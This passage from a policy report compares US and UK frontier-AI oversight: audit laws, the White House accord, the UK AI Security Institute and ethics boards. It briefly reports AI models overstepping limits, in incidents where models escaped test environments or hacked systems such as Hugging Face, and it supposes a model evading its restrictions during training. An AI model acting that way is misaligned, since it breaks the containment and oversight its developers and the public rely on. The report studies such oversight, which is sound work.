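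Business groups objected to the commission. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that seven people could not have the expertise to judge AI in fields as different as health care and finance. It also asked whether the standards would be advice or rules, and whether the state's usual rule-making procedure would apply. TechNet, a trade association, feared that companies would face conflicting standards in different states, and cited a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

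The final law has no commission and no advanced standards. These changes meet many of the objections, though the objectors may not have caused them. Civil society and workers would each have had a seat on the commission, so they also lost a guaranteed role. The agency must now convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but it has to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate".

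*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as enacting one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel, which is partly true. The panel recommended third-party evaluation, and the law should make it easier to identify a competent evaluator. But the panel also wanted to protect researchers who test a model without being hired by its developer, and SB 813 deals only with assessors whom somebody has engaged.

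### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and its audit requirement applies from 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, as did AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI auditing.

The auditor must have access to all the materials reasonably needed to check the developer's compliance. The audit report must explain any significant failures, assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit methods and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The committee in California summarised these terms while Pritzker was considering the bill.

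| Question | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer need an outside auditor? | Yes, every year, if its revenue exceeds $500 million | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | Whoever commissions the assessment; the state decides which organisations may hold the official designation |
| Who pays? | The developer, as the client | The company may pay, at market rates and regardless of the result |
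| Who sees the result? | The attorney general and the state emergency agency may obtain the report; the public gets a summary | The law does not require the company to send it to the state or publish it |
| What follows a bad finding? | The attorney general may seek a penalty for breaking the law | No automatic consequence; the audit may become evidence in a lawsuit |

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before employees use the model, but skips the test for one. In Illinois, the auditor would have to report and explain any significant lapse of this kind, and the attorney general could read the report and seek a penalty. The developer would also have broken California's SB 53, but that state's attorney general would have to learn of the lapse some other way, perhaps from a whistleblower.

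If a company's framework promised only a superficial test and the company carried it out, the Illinois auditor could report that the company had complied, even if the model was dangerous. A verification organisation in California could examine whether the model was dangerous, but only if the company invited it to.

The two laws could complement each other if Illinois developers chose auditors that California had designated, but California's criteria are not due until the day the Illinois requirement begins.

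### Can an auditor be independent of a company that pays it?

In both states a developer can hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the developer satisfied. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), published six days after Newsom signed SB 813, warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the paper also warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", requirements that shield established companies from new competitors.

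CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers had wide discretion to decide whether the law covered their software, so a missing report did not necessarily mean a violation. The Illinois law leaves less room for discretion, because revenue and training computation are easier to establish than how much an employer relied on software.

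In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Scholl compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency was reluctant to give the highest rating, a bank could go to another, so the ratings stopped reflecting the real risk. Government approval of the agencies did not prevent this, because the penalties for a bad rating came years later and were too small to threaten an agency's survival.

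The comparison fits the early version of SB 813 better than the final law. Banks needed high ratings to sell their loans, and certified developers would have gained protection in court. Under the final law, a developer gains much less from an assessment, so it has less reason to look for a lenient assessor, but also less reason to hire any assessor. The pressure on auditors to be lenient could return if insurers or large customers required a favourable report.

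Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, made its case for the model before CDT's paper appeared. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that companies cannot be trusted to assess their own work. The government would set safety outcomes, and licensed expert organisations would compete to check whether AI systems achieved them. Companies would opt in to gain public trust and greater legal certainty.

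Competition could reward accurate auditors if the public could identify them. This would be difficult in AI because the disasters that matter most are rare, so a careless auditor might go years without being proved wrong. Until then, developers could compare auditors much more easily by price, speed and leniency.

Fathom also welcomes proposals for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. Anthropic had made similar suggestions in June 2026, including government funding. Pooled funding would address Scholl's objection more directly than competition does. If developers paid into a common fund and a public body assigned the auditors, an auditor could criticise one company without losing its next contract. Neither state has adopted such a fund.

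The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. An insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated a risk, so it has a good reason to be careful about harms it can price. An auditor, by contrast, has usually collected its fee by the time anything goes wrong. The insurer's incentive is weaker for a catastrophe that would cost more than its capital, because it cannot lose more than it has.

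Evaluators may depend on AI companies for jobs and access to models. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment check in a standard by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, overlooks recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator may also soften a report to get access to the company's next model. SB 813's ban on payment for a good result would not prevent this, although the agency could cover job offers and future access in its criteria.

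David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Such ties are a good reason to require disclosure, though they do not show that METR has changed a finding. SB 813 partly does this by requiring verification organisations to report relevant changes in their funding.

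There are few evaluators, which makes strict rules on independence harder to apply. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that most are non-profits and that it is unclear who would fund a larger role for them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that small organisations can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. Excluding everyone who has worked for a frontier developer would leave even fewer evaluators, so a waiting period between employment and auditing would be more practical.

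Auditors also need access to confidential information. Illinois gives them a legal right to materials, whereas a verification organisation in California would have to negotiate access in its contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments today lack features normal in older industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

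### What takes the place of an ethics committee?

In these states, the company does most of what an ethics committee would do. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not require outside reviewers, so every reviewer can be an employee, even a manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

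After a company decides to train or release a model, employees can report dangers, auditors can find broken promises, the attorney general can seek penalties and injured people can sue, but none of them has to agree to the decision beforehand. SB 1047's prohibition would have come closer to a committee's power to refuse, although a court would usually have applied it after the developer had gone ahead.

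Auditors can measure whether a model helps people write malicious code, but an ethics committee would also ask whether the model's benefits justify the remaining risk and whether that risk is fairly distributed. Civil rights and workers' groups have a legitimate interest in those questions. The seats they lost on the California commission would have let them raise those questions, but only when the commission set general standards.

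Broadband Breakfast quoted Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the CDT paper, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". An ethics committee with a veto would be one such tool. A regulator with the power to order corrections before release would be another, and it would not require every company to set up its own committee.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

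Congress could pre-empt these state laws by passing a federal statute that prevents states from enforcing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. CDT's *A Leading Source of Public Interest Expertise* recounts that, after senators revised the proposal, CDT and more than 140 other civil society organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders to oppose it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that July.

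In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California and Illinois both enacted further laws in 2026. But the prospect of a lawsuit may make other states hesitate.

The main bill to watch is now the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan pair of House members introduced in July 2026. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuse, describes the bill's pre-emption clause as targeted and subject to exceptions. The bill would require yearly compliance audits of large developers, overlapping with the Illinois law. The very largest developers would also have to hire federally licensed verification organisations to judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate. That would fill the main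 gap in the Illinois audit, which can find that a company has followed a weak framework but does not require it to strengthen that framework.

OpenAI supports the bill, and said when Newsom signed SB 813 that it would prefer Congress to require independent assessment nationally. A single federal requirement would spare companies from conflicting state rules and cover developers nationwide. Replacing state audits with federal ones would be worthwhile for the public only if the federal audits were at least as strong. If Congress overrode the Illinois requirement before 2028 and the federal audits started later, the largest developers could go without a compulsory audit in the meantime.

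## What happens where voluntary commitments take the place of statute?

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a national statute on frontier AI. Both governments instead ask developers for voluntary commitments and rely on experts to test models. President Trump and six technology companies signed a safety accord in September 2026 that leaves each company to arrange its own checks. In Britain, a public institute tests frontier models before release, but only if their developers agree.

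### The White House accord

Trump signed the accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 with five chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed for that company. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign. Trump posted the accord online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but the document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

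Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a commitment in which each company promises four layers of "controls and audits". The first layer mentions "alignment", meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend.

| Undertaking | Who does the checking | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack other systems | The staff who run the controls | Which tests to run, and which results should stop a release |
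| A team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Other employees | How much authority the team has over product managers |
| Independent assessment of whether the controls work as intended | An outside auditor or evaluator | Whom to hire, how often, and whether to publish the results |
| Oversight of all this work by an independent committee of the board | Company directors | Which directors count as independent |

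Under the accord, an outside evaluator checks whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, so a developer with weak controls could pass, as it could in Illinois's compulsory audit. In Illinois, the attorney general can at least obtain the auditor's report, while the evaluator's report under the accord goes to the company's own directors.

Directors can normally overrule a chief executive, so a board committee could stop a dangerous release. But its independence depends on who owns the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect directors, so he would probably replace a committee that defied him.

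Breaking the accord carries no penalty of its own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and no agency is charged with enforcing it. Other laws might still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often brought cases against firms that broke their own privacy policies. It could try the same argument here, but the accord's wording is so loose that a company that had hired any evaluator at all could claim to have kept its promise. California's SB 53 offers a firmer route because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If a developer copied the accord's four layers into that framework, the state could fine it for ignoring them.

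The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. This consultation is narrow, since the reported terms include no role for independent researchers or civil society. The signatories accept that turning the four layers into law may one day make sense.

The federal government's access to unreleased models is also voluntary. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered three departments to create a classified process for measuring AI's cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for early access to frontier models. Representative Andy Ogles described the order at a hearing transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

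### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the companies had already promised closer scrutiny than the accord requires. In a 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, as the news agency ANI reported that month.

Embedded evaluators could see much that they would miss by testing only a finished model. If a model tried to get around its restrictions halfway through training, for example, they could ask why the developers had carried on, and later compare internal records with the company's public statements. But a company that has invited evaluators in can also limit what they see or ask them to leave.

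It is unclear whether either company had evaluators in place by early December. Each could settle this by naming its evaluators and publishing the terms of their work, including whether they may report a danger without the company's consent. In November, Amodei went beyond company pledges and proposed principles for legislation in a second part of his essay. These include independent evaluators, testing, auditing and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

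### A financial regulator as a model

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and can fine or expel them. The industry funds FINRA, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

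Hassabis proposed that companies submit their models up to 30 days before release to a body that would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the US once the process had been shown to work. Three days after he published the idea, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recounts this history and identifies five problems the designers would have to solve.

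The most familiar problem with an industry-funded evaluation body is that companies would be paying for their own evaluation. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public governors a majority on its board, but those governors can develop their own conflicts of interest. A body with early access to every company's models would also be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be sensitive for national security. Foreign governments might not accept an American body funded by American companies, and the public might not trust one that ignored jobs and privacy. Evaluators are scarce, and they have no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. Unless the body had guaranteed access, it could test only what companies chose to show it.

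In the article, two writers from the Council and one from the Brookings Institution suggest that only neutral funders pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers could fund shared testing equipment. This would keep developers from buying influence over the standards, but it would not give evaluators a right to see the models.

FINRA has such rights because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. If FINRA expels a firm, the firm loses most of its business. A developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could go on selling its models. Making membership compulsory is therefore the crucial step in Hassabis's plan, and it would probably need an act of Congress. The September accord did not create the body, and it lets companies choose their own evaluators.

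### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would make outside audits compulsory nationwide. Unlike the accord, the bill would also have outsiders judge whether the largest developers' safety frameworks are good enough.

The FRONTIER Act has little time left, because it will lapse and have to be reintroduced unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In mid-September, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other House members wrote to the chamber's leaders, pointing to dozens of bipartisan bills and asking them to "immediately take up legislation" on AI oversight, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The House then left a day early for a recess that was to last through the November elections.

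The bill would need the signature of Trump, who called fears about AI a "hoax" in the same week as the letter. He signed the accord two weeks later, so he may object more to making safety measures compulsory than to the measures themselves.

### What the UK's AI Security Institute may test

The British government set up the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. Its staff test models for dangerous capabilities and study how well safeguards work. In autumn 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its biological and cyber capabilities, its ability to write software and the strength of its safeguards.

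It could do this because Anthropic agreed. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, explains that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that it has no statutory power. The committee adds that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block a release that poses an unacceptable risk. The institute can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, without special permission, but by then everyone else can download it too.

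A developer can also decide how useful a test will be. It may hand over the model only a few days before launch, when a delay would be expensive. Or it may provide only the version with all safeguards switched on, so testers learn how well the safeguards work but little about what the model could do if someone removed them.

The UK's AI Security Institute is still much better equipped than its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The American centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The British institute's technical skill gives companies a reason to cooperate, because it may find a weakness that their own staff have missed. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with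 keeping Britain in touch with AI development in the US and China, but says its position is delicate as calls for regulation grow.

### What the Commons committee wants

The most detailed of those calls is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November. The governing Labour Party holds seven of the committee's 11 seats, so the criticism does not come mainly from the opposition. At the first hearing, on 13 October, the committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, put their evidence to representatives of four developers, and then heard from the institute and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

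The committee found ten gaps in British safeguards. It praised the institute's work but said voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Developers told the MPs they would not release an unsafe model. But the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports.

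Under the committee's proposals, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. A regulator separate from the institute could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The committee wants the government to introduce a bill in the next parliamentary session.

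Suppose the institute found that an unreleased model gave useful help with a biological weapon, but the developer thought its filters would block such requests. At present, the developer decides whether to release the model. Under the committee's plan, elected ministers would already have made the value judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and they would have to defend it in Parliament. The institute would provide the technical evidence, and the regulator could delay the release.

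Keeping the institute separate from the regulator should help it stay on good terms with the companies, whose engineers may speak less freely to someone who can punish their employer. But separation would only partly protect this relationship, because the regulator would presumably act on the institute's findings. Companies would therefore have a new reason to refuse the institute access, making a legal right of access more important.

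A British regulator would also have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, most leading developers have their headquarters in the US and China. Britain could stop an American company from offering a model to British customers, but could not halt a training run in Texas. It would have more control over work at Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Open-weight models from China are the hardest case because Britain cannot control their release and copies would remain in circulation after a ban. The committee therefore also wants an international convention, though it says ministers should not wait for one before acting at home.

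Besides legislation on frontier models, the committee recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, and criminal penalties for using models to cause harm. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for an AI bill and a single regulator, placing more emphasis on people's right to know when AI is used in decisions about them and to challenge the result.

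### The British government's position in December 2026

The government has not ruled out new law. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government did reject a call from more than 70 MPs and peers to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

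Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, took a more urgent tone on 30 November, the day after he received a letter from the institute. He read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development, though how far it would go was highly uncertain. The institute had no power over companies, but it had influenced the head of government within a day. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

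Burnham proposed four "guardrails". People should stay in control of AI systems, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. He presented these as the basis for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude when Britain hosts the G20 group of large economies in November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

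The guardrails on incident reporting and independent checks overlap with the Commons committee's recommendations, but in Britain they were still only requests in early December. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a formal reply to the proposed bill was not due until January. Burnham's plans may also change. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* says AI had seemed a peripheral issue for him when he took office, and casts doubt on whether he will keep to his timetable.

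### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain also has a new set of ethical principles that expressly avoids regulation. In September 2026, King Charles invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House, in Scotland, to consider whether they could agree on principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts international policy meetings, helped run the confidential discussions that followed. The king launched the result, the Dumfries House Principles, at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.

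The principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, "prudence at the frontier", human accountability, new opportunities in work and education, and a fair division of benefits and burdens. They are meant to help people judge their choices and ask the right questions, and IT-Online (2026) reports that their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The National describes the principles as industry-backed and reports that executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch.

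Under one principle, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A court or regulator would need much more detail to decide a case. If a bank's chatbot, built on another company's model, gave customers disastrous financial advice, the principle would not determine whether the bank or the developer should pay, or how much. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers would have to put them into practice, which includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

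A British bill could still draw on the principles, just as European legislators drew on the 2019 ethics guidelines when they wrote the AI Act. But the Commission published its expert group's guidelines in draft and invited comments, whereas the Dumfries House discussions were confidential, so the public cannot tell whether a company argued for a stricter principle or had one removed.

### Do the companies keep their promises?

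Speed is the clearest advantage of voluntary commitments. The White House accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, while the EU's Code of Practice took more than nine months to draft, on top of the years spent on the AI Act itself. Promises are also easier to revise than statutes, which matters because people still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions unanswered.

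Voluntary arrangements can also reach companies that a government has no power to compel. The British institute has examined American models before release, although it has no legal power over them. Companies also sometimes restrain themselves. At the June hearing, Ogles described a model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release and had shared with about 50 large companies so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety.

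The record on access is less encouraging. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Within months, the institute had failed to get this access to some developers' models, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. A committee of MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. The agreement contained no other sanctions, so public naming was about the strongest one available.

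Voluntary disclosure has a similar weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported incidents in 2026 in which their models had escaped test environments or broken into other systems, although they might have preferred to keep these incidents quiet. But in their September letter the American representatives noted that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its model had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They concluded that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting". Such reporting leaves out incidents that a company fails to detect, as well as those it detects but does not report, which outsiders cannot count. These events came before the accord, so they do not show that anyone has broken it, but they do show that companies were struggling with the controls that its first layer describes.

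Cooperation can also bring officials and companies too close together. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her letter does not show that Clifford did anything improper, but a government that depends on a company's goodwill will find it hard to object to such appointments.

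Some of the signatories want binding rules. OpenAI has called for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessments and rules on when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. TechRadar points out that this partly serves OpenAI's own interests, because a rich company can afford expensive tests more easily than a smaller rival. A less cynical explanation is that voluntary restraint puts a company at a disadvantage. When Anthropic delays its work by six weeks, its competitors can use the time to catch up or pull ahead, and the more a promise holds a company back, the harder it is to keep alone. A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would remove that disadvantage, at least among the companies it could reach.

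## What have ethics boards in companies and universities been able to change?

Stanford University runs the best-studied ethics review of AI research. Its Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, considers harm to society, which American institutional review boards must exclude. Researchers who win a grant from the university's main AI institute get the money only after completing the review. Ethics boards at companies have mostly had less leverage, and some could only advise. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, but the public learns little about when it has done so.

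### How Stanford made funding depend on review

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the review's design and first year. Applicants submit a statement with their proposal, describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also say which principles would reduce those risks and which features of their design apply them. The organisers added the second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

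The institute judges scientific merit first and sends the ethics panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two professors read each one, one from the project's own field and one with a different perspective, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying cases. It can clear a project at once or ask the researchers to respond, sometimes over several rounds. First-round comments are anonymous so professors can criticise a colleague's project without damaging their relationship. The panel then sends the institute a recommendation. It can delay a grant but not veto it, because the institute insisted on keeping the final decision.

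In the first year the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, or 39 per cent of the total, and eventually recommended all 41 for funding.

One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system that learned to maximise long-term engagement would neglect the pupils most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors assuming a teacher would be in the room, and to test them with diverse groups of pupils. Another team wanted to build a system to measure stress at work, but an oppressive employer could use it for surveillance. That team promised to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper it published. The panel accepted both teams' changes.

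Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58 per cent of them said the review had influenced their project's design. Among those whose proposals the panel had sent back, 67 per cent said so. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again.

These figures are encouraging but weak evidence. The review's designers ran the evaluation themselves, without a comparison group or a measure of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few participants had applied to the programme because it included ethics review. The survey left out the six large grants, where the panel had intervened most. It also measured only researchers' opinions, and nobody checked later whether the finished systems did less harm. The approval of all 41 proposals is ambiguous too. It could mean that the panel fixed the problems or that professors were reluctant to deny their colleagues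 a grant.

### Ethics flags at an AI conference

Conferences review research later, when it is nearly finished. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main AI conferences, where reviewers can flag papers for ethical concerns. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The researchers compared 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn with the new versions that appeared later.

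In 217 cases the authors did nothing visible about the concern. In another 153 they mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of possible harms. Only 76 papers, or 17 per cent, showed a relevant change in methods or procedures, such as removing personal identifiers or obtaining participants' consent. When the team read 25 complete review histories, it found authors who made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

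The study covers only papers that the original reviewers could no longer influence. It leaves out roughly 640 flagged papers that were accepted or still under the conference's control, whose authors may have changed more. It also misses projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect. On the other hand, some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. The 17 per cent is not directly comparable with Stanford's 58 per cent, because the first figure measures visible changes in papers and the second measures opinions.

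Even so, both studies are consistent with the idea that researchers respond to reviewers who control something they want and who step in while the work is still easy to change. Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend adding an ethics check before the full paper and requiring authors to disclose any earlier ethics flags, in confidence, when they submit the work elsewhere.

Frontier developers don't need university grants, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that reviewers in industry could use other scarce resources as leverage, such as permission to hire staff. For the largest models, the obvious one is computing power. A committee whose approval was required for a large training run would have the same kind of leverage as Stanford's panel, at the same early stage.

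### Two boards that could only advise

Google announced an external advisory council on AI on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. The council could not stop a product or demand to see one. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

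The council never gave any advice, so we can't judge how good its advice would have been, but the episode does show that it had little protection. Google had chosen the members without an outside nomination process, which might have made the choices easier to defend, and the company could dissolve the council by announcing it in a blog post.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up a more productive AI ethics board in 2018. The following year, the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. The board also published its reports, which made its advice awkward to ignore.

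In 2022, Axon ignored its ethics board, which had voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. In June, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced that Axon would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

Resignation turned out to be the members' most effective power. It attracts attention, but members can use it only once, and it removed the people who had objected. The earlier success also proved temporary, because in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. An advisory board can persuade a company, but it cannot hold the company to the decision after circumstances or executives' opinions change.

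### Bodies with formal power

Three frontier developers have given internal bodies more authority, though in quite different forms. This account of Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's councils relies on the companies' public descriptions.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can block | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI nonprofit | The release of any model | Its membership, the conditions agreed with two states and a little court testimony |
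| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, who choose their successors | No model directly, but it can elect and remove company directors | The names of trustees and directors |
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and AGI Safety Council | Management | Under Google's own framework, the release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities | The framework and published test results |

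### OpenAI's committee and the two attorneys general

OpenAI's committee started out in May 2024 as an advisory body to the full board, and the directors leading it included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would examine (OpenAI, 2024). That summer OpenAI added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, to the committee. In September 2024 Kolter became its chair, Altman left it, and the board gave it the authority to delay a release.

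A company can normally take back authority it has given to an oversight board. OpenAI has less freedom to do so because it began as a charity. Its founders incorporated a Delaware nonprofit in 2015 with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the nonprofit later controlled OpenAI's business. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case everyone, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Both officials could therefore object when OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

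After they intervened, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions, and the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI sets them out in more detail:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
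- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive.
- Within a year, a second director had to serve on the nonprofit's board alone.
- OpenAI must warn California before making material changes to the committee's authority, and its executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

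The second condition is unusual because directors of a business generally have to consider its owners' financial interests. A director who voted to shelve a profitable model would normally have to explain the cost, but an OpenAI director who let that cost influence a safety decision would break the company's charter.

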